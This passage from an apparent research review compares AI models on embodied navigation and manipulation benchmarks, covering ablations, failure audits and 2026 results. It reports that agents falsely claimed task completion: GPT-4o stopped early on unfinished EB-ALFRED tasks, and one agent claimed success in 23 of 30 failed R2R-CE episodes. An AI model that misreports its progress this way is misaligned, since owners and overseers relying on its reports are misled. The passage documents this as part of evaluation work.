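| InternVL3-78B (open-weight) | 39.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o without images | 58.0 | 56.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 |

No model led in all four environments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average over the two household environments, with 64.0% on EB-ALFRED and 68.0% on EB-Habitat. GPT-4o led in navigation with 57.7% and in manipulation with 28.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to GPT-4o on household planning but completed less than half as many navigation tasks. Household planning scores were therefore a poor predictor of how well a model chose movements.

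GPT-4o completed 66 of the 228 manipulation tasks, or 28.9%, and about 52% of all 1,128 tasks. Some summaries give 28.9% as its average over the whole benchmark, probably because the abstract by Yang and colleagues gives the figure as the best model's score "on average" in a sentence about manipulation.

The benchmark's first version covered 19 models, and the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 24. It adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven open-weight models from the InternVL3, Ovis2 and Gemma 3 families, and drops three variants of InternVL2.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the lead on EB-ALFRED with 67.7%, and in manipulation it completed 65 tasks, one fewer than GPT-4o. InternVL3-78B came within 4 points of GPT-4o in three of the four environments, but was 17 points behind on EB-ALFRED.

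Score differences of a few points deserve little weight. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's navigation score fell from 45.0% in the earlier version by Yang and colleagues to 40.0% in the final one, a difference of 15 tasks out of 300 for a model with the same name on the same benchmark.

### Base tasks and long-horizon tasks

Yang and colleagues call long-horizon planning the most difficult subset. Many models scored much lower on it than on the base tasks, especially in EB-Habitat. Each cell below gives the base score, then the long-horizon score, in percent.

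| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 / 54 | 86 / 64 | 55.0 / 55.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 / 0 | 74 / 14 | 31.7 / 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 / 52 | 96 / 58 | 66.7 / 26.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68 / 70 | 90 / 46 | 50.0 / 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62 / 58 | 82 / 26 | 63.3 / 13.3 |

In EB-ALFRED, one of the two household environments, a long-horizon task takes more than 15 actions even if the agent makes no mistakes, so the 30-action limit leaves less room for errors than in a base task. GPT-4o mini completed none of the 50 long-horizon tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on them than on the base tasks.

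In EB-Navigation, "long horizon" means that the target is out of view at the start, so the robot has to look around for it. The instruction is as simple as in a base task. The prompt may make the search harder because it advises the model to turn only when it has lost sight of the target, and then only once per plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 63.3% on the base subset to 13.3% on the long-horizon subset, while GPT-4o scored 55.0% on both. The drop for most models is better evidence of trouble with searching than with long plans.

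The long-horizon subset is not always the hardest. In EB-Habitat, GPT-4o completed 64% of the long-horizon tasks but only 36% of the spatial awareness tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had their lowest EB-Habitat scores, 38% each, on spatial awareness.

Some of these spatial instructions are hard to interpret. In one, the robot must move a strawberry to "the right receptacle of the left counter". In the records of Yang and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the counter's right drawer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose its left drawer. Both failed, as did every other model on record. When every model fails a task, the cause may be a shared weakness or unclear wording.

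### What changes without images

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without images, giving it only the instruction, the list of actions and the text feedback. Its success rate in navigation fell from 57.7% to 17.4%. On the long-horizon navigation tasks, where the robot has to find an object, it fell from 55% to zero.

On EB-ALFRED, however, the score rose slightly, from 56.3% to 58.0%. The increase is five tasks out of 300, so it is not good evidence that images do harm. But the 58.0% score does show that GPT-4o could complete most of these tasks without seeing the room. This is possible because the list of actions includes the names of objects in the room, "find" takes the robot to them, and the text feedback includes the reason an action failed.

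Even the visual appearance subset did not require vision. When images were removed, GPT-4o's score rose from 46% to 52% in EB-ALFRED and from 68% to 74% in EB-Habitat. If an instruction asks for a knife in a blue container, for example, a model may be able to guess the container from the list of objects. A high score on this subset therefore doesn't show that a model can recognize colours and shapes.

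GPT-4o completed 32 of EB-Habitat's 50 long-horizon tasks with images and only 18 without, which doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' conclusion that images have minimal effect on high-level tasks. Its average for EB-Habitat fell only from 59.0% to 56.0% without images, because long-horizon tasks make up a sixth of the total and it completed a net five more tasks across the other subsets. Images may matter more on long-horizon tasks because the robot has to visit furniture to find objects and keep track of several at once, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

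Manipulation falls in between. Without images, GPT-4o's score dropped from 28.9% to 16.2%. It could still complete about one task in six because the prompt contains the objects' coordinates. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, scored slightly higher without images (6.6%) than with them (4.8%).

These results limit what can be inferred about a model's vision from a benchmark score. If a model gets the same score with and without images, the score mainly measures how well it plans from text.

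### Feedback, examples and camera settings

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. They ran most of these tests on subsets of about 50 tasks, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so only the larger effects are reliable.

**Text feedback.** On EB-ALFRED's 50 base tasks, removing the messages about whether each action had worked lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10 percentage points (five tasks) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8 (four tasks). A drop makes sense, since a model that doesn't know an action failed has less reason to change its plan. On a physical robot, such messages are available only if other software can detect the failure.

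**Worked examples.** Removing all ten examples from the prompt had a much larger effect, reducing success on the same base tasks to around 40%, from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show the model how to use the simulator's actions. A large part of the original score therefore depended on the prompt, so two studies with different examples can get very different results from the same model.

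In manipulation, removing the numbered detection boxes reduced GPT-4o's base score from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 37.5% to 29.2%. This suggests that without the boxes, the models had trouble matching objects in the image to the list of coordinates. In navigation, the boxes lowered the success rate, perhaps because they covered parts of the image that the model needed to judge the route. The standard setup therefore uses them only for manipulation.

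The researchers compared images 300, 500 and 700 pixels wide. In navigation and manipulation, 500 pixels worked best. On EB-ALFRED, higher resolution raised scores by 2 to 4 points, which is one or two tasks if the test used a single subset. Yang and colleagues suggest that small images lose detail and that large ones make it harder for the model to focus. The evidence for the second explanation is thin, and that explanation may well not apply to newer models.

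Giving the models images from the previous two steps reduced success, especially in manipulation, and so did adding a second camera view, such as one from the robot's wrist. In principle, both should help, because one image can't show what is behind an object or what has just changed. The models of early 2025 seemed to confuse the extra images with the current state, so this finding may not apply to other models.

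EmbodiedBench's worked examples normally contain only text. With images added to two manipulation examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than with two text-only examples, which is eight more successes on the 48 base tasks. Models could therefore use additional images when each one came with its corresponding coordinates and actions.

### How GPT-4o failed

Yang and colleagues reviewed 110 of GPT-4o's failed episodes, ten from each subset of EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation, and assigned the errors to stages of the pipeline. Perception errors are mistakes in describing the image, reasoning errors are mistakes in thinking about the situation or past actions, and planning errors are mistakes in the plan or the actions themselves.

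| Type of error | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 55% | 44% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 23% |
| Perception | 4% | 33% |

In EB-ALFRED, the most common planning errors were leaving out a necessary step (23% of all errors) and trying something impossible (22%), such as picking up a second object while already holding one. In another 17%, the agent failed to notice or correct an earlier mistake, even though the prompt included the history and feedback. In 12%, the agent did not explore enough.

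In a further 13% of the EB-ALFRED errors, the model treated an unfinished task as complete and stopped too early. The simulator checks for success automatically, so stopping gave the agent no advantage. On a physical robot, the same error could be worse than an ordinary failure, because the owner might believe the robot's report that the task is done and not check whether the stove is off.

Perception errors were rare in EB-ALFRED, which fits the finding that GPT-4o did as well there without images. Since poor vision could rarely cause a failure on these tasks, the low error rate doesn't show that GPT-4o saw well. In manipulation, where the model had to match objects to coordinates, a third of the errors were perception errors. In most of these, GPT-4o misidentified an object or its properties, despite the numbered boxes.

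In manipulation, almost all planning errors were inaccurate actions, which made up 42% of all errors. The plans were roughly right, but the model gave the wrong position or angle for the gripper. Fixing this would require better three-dimensional spatial reasoning or a separate program to work out the grasp, not better written plans.

The percentages are approximate. Some categories account for only 1%, which is less than one episode in a sample of 50 or 60, so the researchers apparently counted several errors in some episodes. They took ten failures from every subset, regardless of how often GPT-4o failed there. In EB-ALFRED, it failed 18 base tasks and 27 visual appearance tasks, so the sample overrepresents base failures. The review covers only GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of why other models failed.

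Yang and colleagues describe similar problems in navigation. GPT-4o sometimes missed a target in plain view, or claimed to see one that wasn't there and so stopped searching. It also misjudged distances, for example by taking three steps when two were enough.

### Results on the same tasks in 2026

Researchers still use these environments, but often to test a training method or a memory system instead of the newest general models. The comparison tables in their papers can make old scores look current. *RoboAgent* (2026), which trains a planner on ALFRED's training tasks, includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 67.7% on EB-ALFRED among its comparison scores. *BrainMem* (2026), which tests a memory method in all four environments, uses three proprietary models, all from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

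Some systems also practise in the same environments before the test. In *EmbodiSkill* (2026), agents develop a reusable skill on 1,000 training tasks in each of EB-Habitat and EB-Navigation, and the skill stays fixed during the test. Such results measure something different from the original scores, which came from models given only a prompt and a few examples.

The tasks have been public since 2025, so developers can also adjust their systems to them. A competition at a 2026 workshop partly addressed this problem. Teams first submitted results on EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation, and the organizers would then run the five best systems on tasks the teams had not seen (EmbodiedBench, 2026). Only open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters could take part, so the competition did not test the strongest models.

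The most useful recent comparison of general models, *Look Before You Move* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers part of EB-Navigation. It tested several models on 60 base tasks and 60 common sense tasks, with a limit of 10 steps instead of 20, and averaged the results over two runs.

| Model | Success rate, 10-step limit |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on navigation | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% |
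| OpenAI o3 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without that training | 2% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded almost twice as often as GPT-4o under identical conditions. But these scores are not comparable with those from the original 2025 tests, because GPT-4o averaged 57.5% on the same two subsets then and only 40% here.

The shorter limit probably explains part of the drop. In the original tests, GPT-4o used an average of 15.5 steps per navigation episode. Even if every failed episode used all 20 steps, the successful ones averaged about 12, so a 10-step limit would have cut many of them off. The prompt and the software that reads the model's replies also differed, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown.

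These differences can also distort comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30%, while the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59% on these subsets in the original tests. Gemini 3 Flash scored 12%, compared with 64% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newer models probably scored lower because they handled this prompt badly or used up their ten steps looking around, not because they are that much worse at walking up to an object.

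The trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B had an advantage here because Qiu and colleagues trained it on 1,200 purpose-made navigation episodes in a format that matched the test's. It beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points, or about seven tasks out of 120, so it is uncertain which model is better. Qwen's rise from 2% to 84% with training is far too large to be chance. A small model can therefore learn a narrow navigation task from a modest amount of data, but some of the gain may come from learning the format.

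Qiu and colleagues did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026. For those models, the closest substitute is a broader test with different tasks. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines tasks from 32 existing sources with new ones. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of 157 planning tasks and 41.8% of 182 manipulation tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 70.1% and 44.0%.

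Manipulation was still harder than planning for both models, as it had been for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, scored nearly as well in manipulation (47.8%, the highest of the ten models) as in planning (48.4%). The gap between 28.9% and 47.8% does not measure progress since 2025, because the tasks, aids and step limits differ from EmbodiedBench's.

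## Simulated navigation with single movement commands

In EB-Navigation, the robot only has to get close to an object in one room. Other navigation benchmarks use 3D scans of whole buildings, where an agent may have to pass through several rooms and decide for itself when it has arrived. Researchers have also tested many of the models released in late 2026 on these larger benchmarks.

### Three kinds of navigation task

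R2R-CE and RxR-CE test whether an agent can follow a description of a route. R2R-CE (2020) is the "continuous environment" version of R2R (Room-to-Room), a 2018 benchmark in which the agent jumped between fixed viewpoints. RxR-CE works the same way as R2R-CE but has longer routes. In both, the agent has to match the words to what it sees and keep track of how much of the route it has completed.

In ObjectNav, the agent must find a type of object, such as a television, without directions. It has to guess which rooms are likely to contain one and remember where it has already looked.

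**Exploring to answer a question.** In HM-EQA, the agent explores a building to answer a multiple-choice question about it, and the episode ends when it picks one of four answers. Its final position doesn't affect the score. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 50% is much less impressive here than in the other two tasks. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent found the evidence, as Garg and colleagues showed with an agent that never reached its targets.

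### An interface with two tools

The most extensive test of current models on these tasks is *Embodied Agents Take Control*, which first appeared in July 2026 and has since been revised several times. It examines how well a general model can navigate without special navigation software. Each model was connected to a simulated robot through a coding harness: Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI's Codex CLI or the open-source mini-swe-agent.

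In the basic setup, the model has two tools. One returns a single image from the robot's forward-facing camera, which covers 90 degrees. The other carries out a list of up to 50 movements, each a short step forward, a small turn or a stop. It then returns the number of movements carried out and the number remaining, but no image, so the model must use the camera tool to see the result.

The model gets no map, no position or heading, and no signal when the robot hits something, so it can infer a collision only from two images that look the same. Its only memory is the current conversation, which starts over with each episode.

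A short briefing explains the tools and the success rule and suggests turning in place to look around. For ObjectNav, the researchers added commands to tilt the camera. For HM-EQA, they replaced the stop command with a tool for submitting an answer.

One logged R2R-CE episode shows how the loop works and how it can go wrong. The agent had to reach a sink in a house with two sinks in its kitchen area.

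1. The robot started out facing a wall. The agent turned it around, steered it past the dining table and entered the kitchen aisle, all of which was correct.
2. In the ninth image, the correct sink was visible through a doorway at the end of the aisle. The agent wrote that it would "see if there's another sink ahead".
3. It never made that check. It turned towards a nearer sink, set into the kitchen island.
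4. It stopped after 55 of its 500 permitted movements and declared that it was "well within 3 meters" of the goal. The actual distance was 4.60 m.

The agent had ample budget left to look through the doorway. It had also identified the right check, so neither its visual perception nor its knowledge of kitchens explains the failure.

### Scores on routes and questions

The researchers tested fourteen Anthropic and OpenAI models on the same 100 R2R-CE episodes, three times each. Success rates ranged from 38.0% to 83.0%. One human tester, who used the same two tools on the same episodes, reached 94%.

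| Model | Success rate | Model calls per successful episode | Model calls per failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 35 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 29 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7% | 25 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.0% | 28 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 43 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.7% | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 45 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.7% | 35 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7% | 53 | 83 |
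| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3% | 78 | 113 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 41 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 47 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.0% | 42 | 62 |

Every model made more calls in its failed episodes than in its successful ones. An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign, although harder routes in the failed episodes may explain some of the difference.

The choice of model mattered far more than the harness. In an earlier version of the study, success rates with the open-source harness ranged from 5% for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to 72% for Claude Fable 5. Switching a model to its vendor's own harness changed its success rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More reasoning had mixed effects. At the maximum reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5's success rate rose from 68.3% to 78%, but GPT-5.6's rose by 6 points in one harness and fell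 by 5 in another.

A second paper, *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports similar figures for GPT-6 Astra, also with a single camera: 75.7% at medium reasoning effort and 81.3% at the highest setting. This is not a fully independent check, because the two papers share an author, Qi Wu, and use the same 100 episodes.

On RxR-CE, the agent reached 89% and the human tester 83%. This is weak evidence that models navigate better than people, because the gap is only about six episodes in 100 and another person might have scored higher or lower.

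The RxR-CE result also reverses a finding from the earlier version of the study. Claude Fable 5 completed only 26% of 100 episodes in that version, and the researchers took this as a sign that agents could not yet handle long routes. The best R2R-CE score at default settings rose by about 12 points between the two versions, so better models alone seem unlikely to explain the 63-point rise on RxR-CE. Changes to the test setup may have contributed.

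On HM-EQA, Claude Fable 5 answered 76.2% of 500 questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the best published system built specifically for that benchmark. The number of questions makes this the most precise of the study's navigation results.

**Possible training on the benchmarks.** The R2R routes have been public since 2018, so the models may have seen the instructions, the buildings or even the routes in training. Remarks by two agents suggest at least general familiarity with R2R. The briefing never names the benchmark, yet one agent wrote that its position was "too far for a standard R2R path". Another reasoned that the route should be around three hops and 10 m long, which fits the fixed viewpoints of the original version. Knowing the usual route length could help an agent decide when to stop.

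Both of those agents failed their episodes, so they evidently had not memorized the goals. Claude Fable 5 also completed 84% of 100 episodes on VLNVerse, a newer benchmark from 2025, which suggests that its skill is not limited to the R2R buildings. These results do not rule out some benefit from training on the test data. Testing on newly scanned, unpublished buildings would be a better check.

### Credit for objects that nobody labelled

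ObjectNav's scores depend on how completely people labelled the buildings. An agent can do what the briefing asks and still fail, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the unlabelled television and the sink in the kitchen island.

Scores are higher under the study's second measure, visibility-adjusted success, because it counts such episodes as successes if the target is in view. If the human tester's estimate of their own success rate was right, about one episode in ten was a success that the official 1 m rule counted as a failure.

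A weakness of the adjusted score is that a person or a model has to judge from the image whether an unlabelled object is really a television. Seeing an object is also easier than reaching it, so the official distance rule may be a better measure for a robot that has to fetch something, provided the labels are complete. Older ObjectNav results use only the official rule, so they should be compared with the newer models' official scores.

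### Adding waypoints, maps and fixed procedures

The basic interface lacks equipment that many real robots have. The researchers found that whether extra tools helped depended on the model and on whether it was required to use them.

In one experiment, the model had to choose between waypoints instead of individual movements. A separate network, trained to find walkable places from depth data, suggested up to five waypoints, which the harness drew as numbered circles on views in four directions. The model picked a number, and the robot went to that waypoint.

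| Model | Single movements | Imposed waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 72% |

The smallest model gained 38 points, so it understood far more of the instructions than its 5% score suggested. It mainly struggled to turn that understanding into movements. The two strongest models in this comparison gained about 1 point each, well within the noise.

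The version with waypoints also let the model see in four directions at once instead of one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The wider view, rather than the waypoints, could explain part of the large gains for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which is a small model.

On VLNVerse, which simulates the robot's motion in more detail, imposing waypoints made strong models perform worse. Claude Fable 5 fell from 84% to 80% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 78% to 72%. Those drops are small for 100 episodes, but the collision rate rose from 7 to 27 for Fable 5 and from 6 to 35 for Sonnet 5. On a physical robot, the extra collisions would matter more than the lost percentage points.

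When Claude Fable 5 could choose between waypoints and single movements, it succeeded in 76.7% of episodes, compared with 68.3% with movements alone and 69% with waypoints alone. It typically used waypoints to cover distance and then switched to short movements near the goal, although the prompt didn't suggest this. The median episode took 112 seconds, compared with 210 with movements alone.

The researchers also tested mapping tools that give the model the robot's estimated position and heading, a floor plan that fills in as the robot walks, and a record of its path. The model can name places on the map and preview a route before taking it. With these tools and optional waypoints, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88%, about 6 points higher than with the basic interface but still below the human tester's 94% without a map.

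**Fixed workflows.** In many earlier navigation systems, the designers' code decides when to consult the model, what to show it and what to do with the reply. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside two such published systems, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, on the same 100 episodes. Such workflows lowered the scores of strong models, plausibly because they take away decisions that a strong model makes well, such as when to look again or turn back.

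The opposite approach can still make sense for small models. In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which, at each step, a small model mostly identifies which direction looks most like the goal and assesses whether the current view justifies stopping. Other software builds the map and plans the route. The team tried thirteen ways of giving the model more control over navigation, and none brought a reliable gain. When they removed components one at a time, they found that the one that decides when to stop mattered most.

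Their agent had a higher average success rate than four other systems on part of VLNVerse, although its lead over the strongest of them on less detailed instructions could be due to chance. This result fits reasonably well with that of *Embodied Agents Take Control*, which several members of the team also worked on. In both, a model that can't translate what it sees into movements benefits when software does that for it.

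### Why agents fail

The revised version of *Embodied Agents Take Control* includes an audit of 126 failures that separates the agent's mistakes from faults in the benchmark. An earlier audit sorted all 30 failures from one R2R-CE run of Claude Fable 5 into four types.

| Type of failure | Episodes | Median distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong object or turning | 12 | 17.3 m |
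| Followed roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place | 7 | 4.9 m |
| Missed a landmark and searched ever more widely | 8 | 18.6 m |
| Got trapped by flaws in the scan or by furniture | 3 | 5.5 m |

The first type often begins with an instruction that mentions "the red rug" when the building has several. The agent takes the first match and then treats later evidence as confirmation. In one episode, the first image showed both the correct room and a hall with red carpet. The agent chose the hall, kept finding more red carpet and stopped 21 m from the goal.

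An agent can also reach the right place and then leave. In another episode, the agent stood in the correct doorway and wrote that it was within the 3 m limit. It then reinterpreted the instruction, decided that two parts of the route remained, walked on and stopped 6.21 m past the goal.

In at least 15 of the 30 failures, the agent expressed the correct doubt in its written reasoning. For example, it realized it had taken a wrong turn into the bedroom wing but didn't go back to where it went wrong. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of 50 episodes. GPT-6 Astra could match landmarks to the instructions and revise uncertain judgments, but this did not always lead it to make progress or stop in the right place.

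The agent claimed success in 23 of the 30 failed episodes, at distances of up to 34.1 m from the goal, and it sounded no less confident when it was far away. If it also claimed success in all 70 episodes that it completed, about a quarter of its claims were false. An owner who relied on the robot's reports would often be misled.

Some failures come partly from the benchmark. R2R-CE measures an agent's distance to a marked endpoint, which may be a few metres from the object named in the instruction. One agent stopped about 2 m from the corner of a bar, as a person following the directions might, but it was 3.49 m from the endpoint. In other episodes, holes or stray surfaces in the 3D scan blocked the route.

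Such faults can't explain most of the failures on R2R-CE. The human tester completed 94 of the same 100 episodes with the same tools, so at most six were impossible. At least 24 of Claude Fable 5's 30 failures were therefore on episodes the tester had completed.

Blocked movements are harder to classify. The interface misleadingly counts them as carried out, but an attentive agent can notice that the picture hasn't changed. The larger audit doesn't specify whether it attributes them to the agent or the environment, although this choice affects its split between the two.

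The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers assigned them with a model's help. In the audit of 30 failures, a first pass used only the text logs, and a second pass that checked the images moved seven episodes to a different category. Most failures probably do start with a wrong turn or a wrong object, but small differences between categories are not reliable.

### The same agent on a four-legged robot

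The researchers also put the agent in control of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in an office building. The agent had the same kind of camera view and movement commands as in simulation. They judged the outcomes of these 31 exploratory trials from the recorded images.

The agent's reasoning mostly carried over. In one trial, the robot had to go to either yellow or purple tape, depending on whether a sum in the instruction was correct. The agent worked out that the sum was wrong and correctly drove to the yellow tape. In another trial, it had to bring a remote control to the person wearing white shoes. It identified the right person from the first image and stopped in front of them, but the camera was too low to show whether the robot had received the remote.

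The robot's body caused more trouble. In two trials with the same starting point and instruction, the robot had to leave a room. In the first, it drove all the way through the doorway before turning and reached its target. In the second, it turned as soon as the camera had cleared the doorway, and its rear got stuck against the wall. The agent then wrongly concluded that the robot was facing back into the room, and the robot never reached the target.

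This mistake could not have shown up in the simulator, where turning on the spot never causes a collision. A high R2R-CE score is therefore no evidence that an agent will leave room for the robot's body. But the agent could sometimes recover. In a separate trial, it inferred that the robot's unseen rear had caught on a doorway, freed the robot with small turns and finished the task.

Turns were much less accurate. When the agent commanded a turn of about 90 degrees, the robot often turned only 10 to 30 degrees, but the interface reported the full turn. The agent sometimes noticed the error in the next image and corrected it. In one trial it did not, and the robot followed the wrong heading until the researchers stopped it.

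The agent also struggled with tasks that required it to remember a place from several viewpoints. When told to turn after passing two pillars, it lost count and turned after the third. On a longer route, it saw a robot arm but lost track of it after turning around, then stopped at a cart with a monitor and reported that it was the arm. The mapping tools from the simulated tests might help with such errors, but on a physical robot they would need reliable measurements of how far the robot had actually moved and turned.

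## Simulated manipulation, from table-top arms to a humanoid

Manipulation needs much more precise spatial judgment than navigation. A robot succeeds in R2R-CE if it stops within 3 m of its goal, but a gripper that closes 3 cm to one side of a cup picks up nothing. In 2025, the best general model completed only 28.9% of the tasks in EB-Manipulation, even though the prompt listed every object's coordinates. Models from late 2026 score far higher on several newer tests, but for some of the best-known scores, the researchers gave the model demonstrations of each task and did not count its thinking time.

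### How a general model controls an arm

A general model can send gripper positions one at a time, or it can write a program that calculates and sends them. Either way, it works in a loop of looking, moving and checking the result. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, describe one such loop in detail. Their harness, Agent2Act, connects general models to RoboColiseum, a simulated manipulation benchmark. Each round has five steps:

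1. The model receives the current camera images, the measured positions of the joints and gripper, and a short history of its earlier decisions. It can also ask for depth readings, which give the distance to points in the scene with some simulated noise.
2. The model names its next objective, proposes one or more gripper positions, and describes what it expects to see if the move works.
3. The harness calculates whether the arm's joints can reach each position, a calculation called inverse kinematics. It carries out the highest-ranked position that passes. If none passes, it sends the model the reasons.
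4. The arm moves for a limited time, and the model gets new images and a summary of how the actual motion differed from the requested one.
5. The model compares the result with its expectation, then continues, corrects itself or declares the task complete. The benchmark checks separately whether the task succeeded.

Huang and colleagues changed the parts of this loop one at a time to see how much each mattered. They ran GPT-6 Astra once per setup on each of ten tasks, most of which involve picking the right object from several.

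| Setup | Tasks completed | Average decisions | Average arm steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 118.8 |
| No summary of requested and actual motion | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146.0 |
| No depth readings | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158.2 |
| No gripper dimensions or advice on contact | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 186.6 |
| Approximate moves allowed when the exact one fails the check | 10 of 10 | 46.9 | 159.5 |
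| Joint angles instead of gripper positions | 8 of 10 | Similar to full system | 254.3 |

With one run per task, a difference of one or two completed tasks could easily be chance. The differences in time and number of decisions are larger. Without the motion summary, the model made twice as many decisions and took 58 minutes per task instead of 33, because it had more trouble telling whether a move had worked. Removing depth readings had a smaller effect, since the model could still estimate distances from flat images, though the arm took a third more steps. Removing the description of the gripper had the largest effect. The model then tended to keep the gripper at its starting angle and needed three times as many decisions.

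The researchers tested the effect of the history separately, on four arrangements of a task in which the robot puts a block in a box. GPT-6 Astra completed all four with the history and two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it, for more than three hours each time. It completed the other two arrangements about as fast without the history as with it. Four arrangements are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the repeated attempts make it fairly clear that the missing history caused the failures.

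### LIBERO with demonstrations

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a set of household tasks for a simulated arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It comes with recorded demonstrations, and researchers have mostly used it to train and compare VLAs. A policy that sees the same scenes in training and testing can do well by memorizing movements, so later versions change the scenes. LIBERO-Pro varies the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered tasks, according to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), and also varies the camera angle, lighting and sensor noise. LIBERO-Long++ and LIBERO-Ultra-Long consist of longer tasks that combine several skills.

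In October 2026, a team led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime reported in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* that GPT-6 Astra had scored above 95% on LIBERO-Pro, LIBERO-Long++ and LIBERO-Ultra-Long. The procedure that produced these scores relaxed two of the usual limits on a general model.

The first change was to give GPT-6 Astra access to demonstrations. Before the test, the model studied the training data for each task and wrote a "knowledge package" of notes, reference movements, pictures and reusable code. The team then froze the package and gave the model a copy at the start of every episode. The model's parameters did not change. VLAs normally train on the same demonstrations, so this makes the comparison with them fairer, but the resulting score measures how well the model performs after studying successful examples of the task.

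The second change was a step budget of up to ten times the official limit. On LIBERO-Long++, the larger budget can't explain the result, because the model already exceeded 97% within the official limit. The demonstrations probably mattered more. On four tasks from another benchmark, SIMPLE, which uses a simulated humanoid, the demonstrations raised the success rate within the official limit from 70.8% to 90.8%.

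Neither budget counted the model's computing time. A person could do most of these chores in a minute or two, but an average LIBERO-Long++ episode took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes). On LIBERO-Ultra-Long, an episode took nearly two hours and used about nine million tokens. The team estimates the cost at roughly $1 per million tokens.

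### RoboDojo and the value of extra steps

RoboDojo is harder, and the extra steps made much more difference there. Its 42 tasks fall into five groups. In the precision group, a small error in the arm's path can prevent an insertion. The "Open" group has eight tasks with unfamiliar goals, but *RoboDojo* (2026) explains that the skills they require appear in the training data in other contexts.

Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, although Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of only 22.48%. With demonstrations and up to ten times the steps, it reached 81.9% in the SenseTime-led study. Raising the step limit alone roughly tripled the success rate. About three quarters of the episodes unfinished at the official limit eventually succeeded, and the precision group gained the most. The official limit had evidently been cutting off useful corrections.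 The Open group, for which the model had no task-specific demonstrations, had the lowest success rate of the five groups.

The official budgets allow between 8 and 76 seconds of arm movement, depending on the task. Under these budgets, GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the larger budget, an episode took more than three hours on average.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also compares several ways to combine GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The team first trained π0.5 further on RoboDojo.

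| Setup on RoboDojo | Success rate | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 chooses all movements | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews every movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews four movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations, reviewing π0.5 | 54.2% | 19.3 |

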